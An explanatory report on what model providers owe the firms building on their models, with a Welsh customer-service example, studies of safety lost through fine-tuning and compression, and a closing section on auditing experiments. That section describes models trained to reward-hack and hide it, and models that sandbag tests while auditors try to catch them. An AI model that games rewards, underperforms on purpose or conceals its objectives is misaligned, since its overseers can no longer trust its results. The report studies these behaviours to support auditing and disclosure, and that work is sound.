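# Information and access rights along the AI supply chain: what model providers owe the firms that build on their models

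## Who supplies what to whom, and what an integrator cannot see

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply the data, models, hosting and software behind a finished AI product. European Union texts call it the "AI value chain". These chains exist because training a capable model takes more data, expertise and computing power than most firms have. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) expected most organisations to rent models over the internet rather than train their own, because renting takes little money or effort.

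An upstream provider trains a model and supplies it to others. An integrator, called a "downstream provider" in the EU's AI Act, builds a product or system on someone else's model. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, uses the finished system in its own work. Most of the models at issue are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and so are used in many products.

Take a small software company that sells a customer service assistant. A water company in Wales buys the assistant and puts it on its website, where people ask about bills and burst pipes in English or in Welsh. The software company has never held a copy of the language model that writes the replies. It sends each message through an application programming interface (API), a fixed channel for requests between computer programs, to a model running in someone else's data centre, and it pays by the request. Several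 organisations have a hand in every reply:

| Actor | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Firms that collect, clean and label text | Which languages and subjects the training data covers, and how well |
| Upstream provider | The laboratory that trained the language model | Training, built-in safeguards, tests before release, new versions |
| Hosting company | The cloud business that runs the model | Speed, availability, which models are on offer |
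| Integrator | The software company | Instructions to the model, the documents it can consult, any further training, tests of the product |
| Deployer | The water company | Where the assistant appears, who uses it, when a human takes over |

One firm can fill several of these roles, and real chains are longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace links among some 9,700 organisations. Its examples include IBM, which rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and ByteDance, which uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, observes that a company whose only access to a model is sending it queries may understand the system in outline but lack the expertise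 to monitor its risks or correct its errors.

### How a product inherits a flaw

An inherited flaw is a performance or safety problem in a product that comes from the underlying model or data. Many start in the training data. If that data contained little Welsh, the model will probably handle Welsh badly, and every product built on it starts with the same weakness. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on some demographic groups. Any application that relies on the service inherits the bias.

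Other flaws affect the model's behaviour on any subject. A model that invents a plausible answer when it has none will sooner or later describe a refund policy that the water company does not have. The software company also inherits any weak safeguards. The laboratory may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests but tested the refusals mainly in English, leaving the software company to rely on a protection that nobody has checked in Welsh.

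A provider that hosts its model keeps control of it after the sale. It can put a new version behind the same address, so an assistant that passed its tests in March may fail them in April although the software company has changed nothing. The provider can also cut off access. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

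An integrator can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes fine-tuning as able to lessen or worsen dangers already present upstream. A developer interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) used it to fix a flaw. His speech recognition product served children in rural areas, so his team gathered recordings of local accents with the help of local organisations and trained the model further on them. An integrator can do this only if it knows about the flaw and has the means to retrain the model.

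Some faults cannot be attributed to a single supplier. Two components can each pass their own tests but fail when combined, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for individual components may not hold for the assembled system.

### Information, evaluation data and technical access

An upstream provider can pass three things down the chain: information, evaluation data and technical access. Information describes what the model is and how its maker built it, and usually takes the form of written model documentation. Evaluation data means results showing how well the model did on particular tests, together with the test sets, methods and conditions that someone would need to interpret or repeat them. Technical access is the ability to examine the model itself, anywhere from sending it queries to inspecting its weights (its internal numerical settings) or its training data.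 It lets integrators find out how the model handles their own cases.

Suppose the model is inaccurate in Welsh. The documentation might list Welsh as a supported language and add that it made up a tiny share of the training text. A careful reader at the software company would then have reason to worry, but couldn't tell from the documentation how often the assistant would misstate a bill.

A test result would measure the gap. Suppose the laboratory reports 70% accuracy in Welsh and 88% in English on a set of exam questions. Unlike exam questions, Welsh messages to a water company are often complaints, with English words mixed in and street names misspelled. Without the questions and the scoring rules, the software company cannot judge whether the Welsh figure applies to its own product, and it cannot rerun the test when the next version arrives.

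If the company could test the model, it could run 500 real customer messages through it and have a Welsh speaker grade the replies. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it is also incomplete. The company would learn how often the assistant fails but not why. Too little Welsh in the training data, a safeguard that misfires on Welsh and a filter at the hosting company can all produce the same bad reply, and only the first gives much reason to think that fine-tuning on Welsh text would help. The company also would not have thought to grade Welsh separately unless something, perhaps that line in the documentation, had suggested it.

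Integrators' own reports fit this picture. Of the 86 practitioners whom Gao and colleagues surveyed, 96% rated checking the content of a model's original training data as very or extremely important, and 85% agreed that missing benchmarks and evaluation methods were a challenge. One of their 16 interviewees said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Another tested for invented answers with customer support transcripts, which an upstream provider is unlikely to have. Some interviewees relied on the reputation of the company behind the model. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) lists 115 problems with guidance and documentation among developers who reuse existing models, including requests for the original training settings, training scripts and implementation details. Much of this evidence concerns models that developers can download and inspect, whereas a firm that rents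 a hosted model starts with less information.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain "beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with in turn. Past that, it may not know who is involved. The software company knows which laboratory trained its model but not who labelled the Welsh text, or whether anyone did. The horizon also limits what the laboratory can see from the top of the chain, and it has probably never heard of the water company.

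Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing the risk of an AI system requires knowing both how its makers built it and where and on whom it will be used. The provider has only the first kind of knowledge and the deployer only the second, and a model update can make even a good assessment out of date. They conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, so governance by risk assessment is arguably unsuited to these chains.

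That last step seems too strong. The premises show that the knowledge is in the wrong places, which is a reason to move it. Cobbe and colleagues themselves list ways to help firms see further along the chain: tracking data as it flows between firms, legal duties to disclose who supplies whom, and checks by providers on who their customers are. They expect modest results, because customer checks and monitoring of use reveal only a step or two more of the chain. Their 2023 argument is also conceptual and does not measure how far firms can see. The EU has since responded to the same problem by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation.

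A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt but can see only that one. If the assistant declines to discuss a disputed bill, the software company can reread its own instructions, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether an instruction from further up the chain caused the refusal.

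NTIA concludes that information should flow in both directions. Upstream developers have privileged knowledge of the model and should tell deployers what uses they intended. Deployers see the actual effects and should report them back, along with any changes they have made. This exchange cannot cover every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. Suppliers cannot disclose what they do not know, so someone has to test the assembled product.

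### Audits of whole systems, and the aerospace comparison

How often anyone does so is the subject of the review by Davis and colleagues. They searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treat system integration, the way the parts of an AI system work together, as central to an audit. They sorted the audits by the place where things join, and illustrated each with a medical example:

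- **Inter-component integration** is the joining of parts within one system. An auditor might check whether the link that carries patients' records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change the diagnosis.
- **System-environment integration** is the fit between one system and its surroundings, such as the way physicians use a diagnostic system's recommendations when they decide which patients to see first.
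- **Multi-system integration** connects two or more AI systems. A commercial language model summarises patient records, say, and a separate model uses the summaries to predict clinical risk.

Multi-system audits typically involve general-purpose models, which the literature covers least. Fewer than 30% of the 58 documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Those that do mostly examine either the technical risks of the model upstream or the risks of its use downstream. Providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace the whole chain.

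Access to information shaped the audits throughout. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss outside vendors, and Davis and colleagues report that nearly 75% rely on internal auditing, constrained by who could access datasets and model parameters. (The second figure looks like the remainder of the first, so it may include audits that simply don't mention a vendor.) In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside partners for training data and models limited what it and its auditors could examine. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or describe an audit method instead of applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of how researchers think about such audits than of what companies do.

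Measurement tools also focus on the model rather than the full system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which Davis and colleagues cite, covers 791 measures of responsible-AI qualities such as fairness, privacy and transparency, collected from 257 papers. It found that 57.3% of them target the model and only 3% target the full system. These shares are approximate, because one measure can fall into several categories and the collection closed in February 2024. If anything, the 3% overstates how many measures would help an integrator, since most of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption, and would not help a firm looking for bad Welsh. The paper also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced.

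Davis and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, which has had integration audits since the 1960s and requires them for all aircraft. External, independent auditors follow a systematic, traceable process under a standard or certification framework. They test at the level of the fault, so a possible failure of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They look for faults such as components that hand over to one another in the wrong order, safety margins that shrink when someone adds or removes a part, failures that trigger no warning to the people concerned, and unforeseen outputs from unfamiliar inputs. The Welsh example involves a missing warning, because nobody tells the software company about the weakness the laboratory discovers.

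The AI audits in the review met only the requirement to test whole systems, and they met it because Davis and colleagues had selected for it. Most had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

Davis and colleagues open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors that followed. The case shows how much can go wrong in the interactions between parts and between a machine and its operators. But aviation already had mandatory audits, so the case is weaker evidence that audits would have prevented the crashes. The comparison with AI is also limited because auditors need something to audit against, and Brown notes that AI models are so complex and change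 so fast that their features are difficult to specify precisely.

### Why bargaining may not supply the information

An integrator can in principle ask for the information it needs, pay for it, or switch suppliers, but its leverage depends on how many suppliers there are. In the data of Cen and colleagues, the best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of recorded business ties, and 84.6% of those that concern models. These figures count publicly reported relationships, not revenue. They omit private deals, and the search began from 36 large model providers. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. Even so, ties in the models layer are as spread out as they would be among about 28 companies with equal shares, which is some way from a monopoly. An integrator unhappy with one laboratory could often try another, but it would need the same information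 to choose well between them.

Small firms have the least bargaining power. A provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for the core of its product. Cobbe and colleagues describe the take-it-or-leave-it contracts that result, in which the provider disclaims liability and reserves the right to change or withdraw the service at will.

Secrecy also limits what integrators can see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on the early stages of the mapping project, Cen (2025) reported that confidentiality clauses hide much of what passes between firms. Brown cites an American gunshot detection company that treated its system's workings as a trade secret even in court, where defence lawyers could not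 question the technology. But trade secrets need not prevent access. Davis and colleagues say that auditors of medical devices and corporate IT systems routinely get full access, although those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

Even if both firms were well informed, they could still agree to leave the flaw in place, because some of the harm falls on people outside the contract. If the assistant quotes a Welsh-speaking pensioner the wrong amount, she loses money or spends an afternoon on the telephone. Meanwhile, both firms save money, the laboratory by not testing Welsh and the software company by not asking about it. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged such harms but regarded them as "another person's job to address".

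## Experiments on what is lost and what is inherited when one model is built on another

An integrator that cannot inspect its supplier's model depends on the information the supplier passes down and the properties built into the model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AI Supply Chains: An Emerging Ecosystem of AI Actors, Products, and Services*. In one case study, firms pass explanations of their models along a chain. In the other, a provider trains a model to meet a fairness criterion and another firm then fine-tunes it.

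### Explanations passed along a chain

The example is a hiring tool. An employer must explain to a rejected applicant why the tool scored her as it did, but the tool relies on outside services that read her CV and rate her as a candidate. If $x$ is the list of facts about the applicant and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the suppliers' models, the score is

$$f(x) = h(x, f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x))$$

The employer owns only $h$, the last step. It can work out how the score depends on the suppliers' ratings, but not how those ratings depend on the applicant.

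The case study uses local linear explanations, which estimate how much a model's output would change if each input changed a little. LIME, a popular method of this type, makes many small random changes to an input, records the outputs and fits a linear formula to them. For a model $g$ at a point $z$, the explanation is the set of weights $W$ that minimises the average of

$$\lVert g(z + \delta u) - g(z) - W^{\top} u \rVert^2$$

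over random changes $u$, where $\delta$ sets how far from $z$ the method looks. Each supplier sends its explanation down the chain, and the employer multiplies it by the explanation of its own model, following the chain rule of calculus. With exact explanations and smooth models, the product would be right. But LIME works from a limited sample, so every explanation contains some error, and the multiplication compounds the errors.

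As an invented example, suppose the supplier's rating rises by 0.5 for each year of experience and by 0.1 for each certificate, and the employer's score rises by 0.8 for each point of rating. Each year then adds 0.40 to the employer's score, and each certificate adds 0.08. An explanation of the employer's model alone would show that the rating drives the score, but it would show nothing about certificates. Now suppose the supplier wrongly estimates both effects at 0.3. In the employer's combined explanation, a year and a certificate would each appear to add 0.24. An applicant who is 0.4 short of the threshold would conclude that two more certificates will get her the job, when they would add only 0.16.

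Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on how fast such errors grow. In a chain where each model has one supplier, the expected squared error $e$ obeys

$$e_{\text{next}} \le C_3 \, e_{\text{previous}} + C_4$$

at every step. $C_3$ reflects how strongly a model can magnify changes in its input, plus some estimation noise, and $C_4$ is the new error added at each step. Over $d$ models the original error can grow by a factor of $C_3^{\,d-1}$, which the paper describes as exponential in the length of the chain. That description holds only if $C_3$ is above 1. With $C_3 = 1.1$, $C_4 = 0.1$ and a starting error of 0.1, the limit reaches 0.61 for a chain of five models and 1.59 for ten. If each model instead damps changes in its input, so that $C_3 = 0.6$, the limit stays below 0.25 however long the chain gets.

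They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data with 12 features, varying the number of levels and the number of suppliers to each model. They ran each set-up 50 times and compared the chain's explanations for 100 cases per run with those available to someone with access to the whole system. As chains grew longer or wider, the two sets of explanations pointed in increasingly different directions and the median squared error rose. An applicant consistently had to change more about herself to reverse the decision if she followed the chain's explanation. This is partly to be expected, because an exact local explanation points along the steepest route to a better score, so an error will usually make the route longer.

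Hopkins and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe the trends without giving a summary figure. They note that untrained networks would have worked just as well, since only the explanations mattered. The simulation therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not estimate its size in real hiring tools.

Hopkins and colleagues advise lawmakers who require explanations to keep chains short or to demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow. But LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so an employer that can query the assembled tool freely can explain it directly. They set this option aside because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. At 1,000 queries each, explaining 10,000 rejections would take ten million. The problem is the cost of those queries, and a contract that gave integrators cheap queries for testing would do more to solve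 it than better documents would. The theorem doesn't support their broader suggestion that people should be cautious about passing any kind of information down a chain, since nobody multiplies a test score or a list of training languages by a new estimate at each step.

### A fairness property that fine-tuning can undo

The second case study begins with a provider that wants its model's output not to depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. In symbols,

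$$f_p(X) \perp X_1 \mid Z$$

which means that for anyone who already knows $Z$, learning the sensitive attribute $X_1$ gives no further information about the output of the provider's model $f_p$. If $Z$ is the true outcome, this is equalised odds, which requires equal rates of true and false positives across groups. If $Z$ is empty, it is demographic parity, under which both groups receive positive results at the same rate. The usual measure of a failure of parity is the gap

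$$\left| P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid A = 1) \right|$$

where $\hat{y} = 1$ is a positive result and $A$ marks the group.

The experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The model had to identify the bird, and the background served as the sensitive attribute. Of every 100 pictures, 40 showed water birds on water, 20 water birds on land, 20 land birds on water and 20 land birds on land. A perfect classifier would label 40 of the 60 water scenes (67%) and 20 of the 40 land scenes (50%) as water birds, a gap of 17 points. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires these rates to be equal, so a classifier that meets it must get some birds wrong. It would make the fewest errors by labelling about seven of the land birds on land as water birds, which would lower accuracy to 93%. Equal false positive rates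 require no such errors, because a perfect classifier has no false positives on either background. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy was easier to combine with equal false positive rates than with demographic parity.

Hopkins and colleagues trained base models to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness, weighted from 0 to 25.6. They then fine-tuned each model on different pictures, again with a range of penalties, producing more than 10,000 models. Stronger penalties in the base model worsened the combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could achieve. The provider's choice of fairness criterion affected these combinations more than the integrator's did, and matching the two criteria brought no consistent benefit. Whatever the provider had done, some fine-tuned models again had large fairness gaps, so upstream fairness did not reliably survive fine-tuning.

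Their theory explains how both can be true. It treats the base model as a fixed set of features, each multiplied by a weight, and fine-tuning as a choice of new weights $r$. The result is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\, C_5 \;\le\; \lVert r \rVert \;\le\; \eta_v \, C_6$$

Here $\varepsilon_p$ is how much the provider's model responds to the attribute it was meant to ignore, $\varepsilon_v$ is the same quantity after fine-tuning, $\eta_v$ is how much the integrator lets its own model respond to some other attribute, and $\lVert r \rVert$ is the size of the new weights. Restoring the suppressed response takes larger weights, and larger weights also amplify responses that the integrator wants to keep small.

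Suppose a provider trains a health model to ignore age, and an integrator wants to use it to screen for a disease of old age. The integrator needs its tool to respond to age but not to a patient's postcode. The model has one feature, which changes by 0.1 with each step in age and by 0.2 with each step in the wealth of the postcode. To get a response to age of 0.5, the integrator must give the feature a weight of 5, which makes the response to postcode 1.0. If the integrator can accept a postcode response of only 0.3, the weight can be at most 1.5 and the response to age at most 0.15. The integrator therefore can't make the tool respond enough to age without making it respond too much to postcode.

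The integrator could recover age without this side effect if the model had another feature that carried only postcode, which the integrator could subtract. It could also do so if the provider hid age in the final weights but left it in the features. $C_5$ and $C_6$ depend on the direction of the weights, and the inequality puts no useful limit on such cases. The integrator could also retrain the features, which requires access to more of the model. The experiment fine-tuned only the last layer of an 18-layer image network, so the loss may be smaller where firms adjust weights throughout a model. It also used only one dataset, with bird pictures standing in for people, so its figures cannot be used to estimate what would be lost in making models fair in hiring or medicine.

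The case for disclosure is still good. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because different upstream choices can produce the same final behaviour. An integrator that sees a poor trade-off cannot tell whether its own data or an upstream penalty caused it. It could fine-tune several base models and compare them, but a line in the documentation giving the criterion and its strength would narrow the search with almost no burden on the provider.

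### Safety evaluations and cascading effects

A safety test faces a similar problem if someone alters the model, or adds to it, after the test. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the combined effects that components along the chain produce by acting on one another. Its example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis. The language model receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply, and the company files a formal report on a man who may only have had a bad week. This could happen even if the language model had passed every safety test.

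Like Davis and colleagues, Neumann and Singh find that audits mostly treat the model and the finished application separately. They add that a test of the application may reveal a failure without showing which interaction caused it, and they propose research on tracing data and changes in behaviour from one component to the next. The paper presents no measurements, so it cannot show how often cascades cause harm. Its argument does point to a limit on retesting by integrators. A test of the whole chatbot could catch the false alarm, but to fix it the firm would need to know what the database and the outside service had passed on.

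### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have measured the effects of fine-tuning more than those of any other change an integrator might make. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes early experiments in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Recent work concentrates on honest integrators, who train on harmless data.

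*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports on a case close to the customer service assistant, in which open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters (weights) were fine-tuned on 5,000 real booking-support messages. On a set of harmful requests, the average rate of strong refusals dropped from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal data. Far less training can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of a benchmark's harmful requests complied with more than 52% after training on 100 harmless examples, even when the researchers picked examples that conflicted least with the safety training.

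An integrator may see its model improve at a task without noticing that it refuses fewer harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Their credit-risk model's decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but its refusal rate on prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending fell from 8.3% to zero.

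The fall to zero refusals is limited evidence, because the published percentages all fit a set of 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none. A model that still refused one such prompt in twelve would refuse none of 24 about one time in eight. The rise in the share of replies that cited attributes such as sex or religion, from 67% to 96%, is stronger evidence. The original model was already failing the lending test before fine-tuning, so part of the problem was an inherited flaw that a general safety score did not show.

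The widest survey, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Changes in safety were large, and models often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the unsafe response rate was 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical, and 4.8% for another medical version. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart at handling commands to a care robot, while three other medical model families were less safe.

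Results for the Qwen3 models are more uniform. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of medical conversations in Japanese, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.60 for safety and its medical version scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter model. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than its base on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups.

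*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council, presents the most serious challenge to the alarming figures. It reports tests of four small models that were fine-tuned on five tasks and asked 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the training data. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then recovered. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was worse on average. Experiments that train a model on 100 examples may therefore measure its safety during a temporary decline, although differences in training method could also explain the different results.

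They also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and that the automatic safety judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some reported losses of safety are therefore probably losses of coherence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that minor changes to the set-up, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, could also shift safety scores substantially.

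But general damage to the model does not explain everything. In one run in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a multilingual model to follow instructions raised its rate of unsafe replies in Korean by 14.1 points, as measured by an automatic judge. Random changes of the same size produced no detectable rise. Fine-tuning the model to summarise news improved its summaries but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers hundreds of models and nine languages, the effect depended on both the training language and the test language, and compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some combinations. A software company that fine-tunes on Welsh messages and repeats only the laboratory's English safety test could easily miss such a change.

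### Compression

A firm can also alter a model without training it. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines quantization of the KV cache, the temporary store of results that a language model keeps while it processes a conversation. A hosting company can compress this cache without changing the model's weights. Across eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, safety broke down suddenly, but at very different levels of compression. Some Qwen models failed at 6 bits, while Gemma models failed only at 2. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not detect the breakdown.

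Milder compression may do no harm. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the evidence on compression after training as inconclusive, citing one study in which moderate compression may have improved resistance to attacks. Methods that train a model for low precision tended to weaken safety. Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models compressed to 3 bits showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items where they had shown none before.

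### What to disclose and what to retest

Estimates of how much safety a model loses through fine-tuning differ, but all the studies indicate that an upstream test result may not carry over unchanged. Even in the reassuring Canadian study, the outcome depended on the model, the task and when training stopped. An integrator that fine-tunes a model therefore has to run its own tests. Seth and colleagues say it is usually the party best placed to do so. Their company sells commercial licences for the software they describe, but the point holds regardless, because nobody else has the finished model before release. The integrator also knows which tests matter, such as prompts about fair lending, which a general-purpose laboratory has little reason to write.

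Retesting still depends on the provider, because an integrator needs a result for the original model under the same conditions to tell an inherited flaw from one it has introduced. As with the Welsh exam score, a refusal rate alone is not enough. The integrator needs either the prompts, judge and settings used to produce it, or access to the unmodified model to run its own test. Ordinary documentation would not meet this need, which calls for rights to evaluation data and technical access.

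Other facts are hard to discover by testing. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues examine how closely a provider's safety-training data resembles the data later used for fine-tuning. An integrator cannot make that comparison unless the provider shares its data or runs the comparison on request. A hosting company can much more easily disclose the precision at which it runs a model, and it should tell the integrator when the precision changes.

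Repair also depends on access. The best method Seth and colleagues tried on the clinical model brought the refusal rate back to 72.0% in about four seconds, but such methods need editable weights and copies of reference models. If the weights are locked, their guide offers the integrator only filters and adjustments made while the model runs. They leave open whether the guide works for models with an unknown history and no training records, which are common among those that firms download from public hubs.

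It is less certain how far these findings extend. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can screen the data and test the result, so the percentages above don't show what happens there. Most of the tests also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is little help in predicting whether it will misstate a Welsh customer's bill. The problem does affect image generators as well as text models. *SPQR* (2025) found that image generators could lose their safeguards after harmless fine-tuning while their pictures stayed as good or improved.

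Many integrators do not change the model's weights. If the software company only writes instructions for a rented model and connects it to the water company's documents, the fine-tuning results do not apply to the software company, and neither would any legal duties that come with modifying a model. Its reason to test the whole assistant is instead the risk of cascades.

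## An auditing experiment in which teams had different access to the same model

The number of inherited flaws an integrator can find by testing depends partly on how much of the model its supplier lets it examine. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on this question, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a concealed flaw and asked four teams to identify it. The flaw was reward hacking, or pursuing a high score in training in ways the scoring's designers did not intend. They planted it partly through documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model not to admit to it.

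*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the flaw. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API queries failed. This fits the view that auditors with deeper access find more, but four teams are very few. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. The experiment also included no sound models, so it could not measure false alarms.

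An automated auditor can play such a game hundreds of times, whereas human teams can play only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor built from a language model, with tools for questioning the flawed model, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity. It found the flaw in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. The inspection tools and the data search were essential to success. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on others. The training data was also unusually informative, since it contained documents about the flaw. An integrator searching a laboratory's data for the cause of bad Welsh would find no document describing the cause, although measuring how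 much Welsh text the data contained would be nearly as informative.

### Widening one team's access

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) kept the same auditing team and varied its access to the models. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. One group of researchers, led by the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag but had unusual traits: one overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded to look like a large one. A second group of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

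In the first phase, these auditors had the weights of all five models but could not train them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three sound models and recommended only one model for release, a sandbagger called Cedar. Prompts unrelated to the task sometimes improved the sound models' scores, which made those models look as if they had been holding back. The probes pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them.

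In the second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models and had another 80 person-hours. They trained a model on a single correct answer and watched for a jump in its test score, since a model that already had the ability should recover it quickly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one sound model, but they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, Oak, so their total rose only to two out of five. Random guessing would average 2.5. They had run out of time before trying the method on the one test where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

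Fine-tuning was better at restoring the performance of sandbagging models than at detecting them. Training on a single example restored both sandbagging models' performance on the task the example came from, but models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Restored performance may be enough for an integrator that mainly wants a working product.

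The rules also barred the auditors from finding out which existing model each of the five came from. This imitated the position of an outside evaluator, but it removed evidence that would have been easy to provide. The padded model was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had for comparison, yet they put the odds that it was sandbagging at 95%, a figure that is probably inflated because the scoring rewarded confident verdicts. One truthful line about the model's lineage, the record of which models and datasets it came from, would have shown that it wasn't sandbagging.

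Only one auditing team took part, and its opponents had designed the models to defeat it. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors used only transcripts and prompts. In 40 person-hours they identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not wrongly accuse any other model. Most inherited flaws, such as poor Welsh, are probably more like those in the practice round, because nobody has trained the model to hide them.

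### Studies in which queries did as well or better

Larger experiments make internal access look less valuable. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and tested them with an automated auditor that had ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text.

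Tools that read or altered internal activity helped the auditor with some models that had learned their flaw from documents, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made the auditor slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confession. Marks and colleagues also planted their flaw through documents, so their experiment may overstate how useful a model's internals are for finding other flaws. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), methods that needed only inputs and outputs again did best, although tools that used the model's internals also helped.

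Some of these methods are only loosely "black-box". The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, or has the model write the user's next message, and an ordinary commercial chat service may permit neither. A provider could therefore strengthen its customers' tests considerably by allowing these methods, without giving access to the model's weights.

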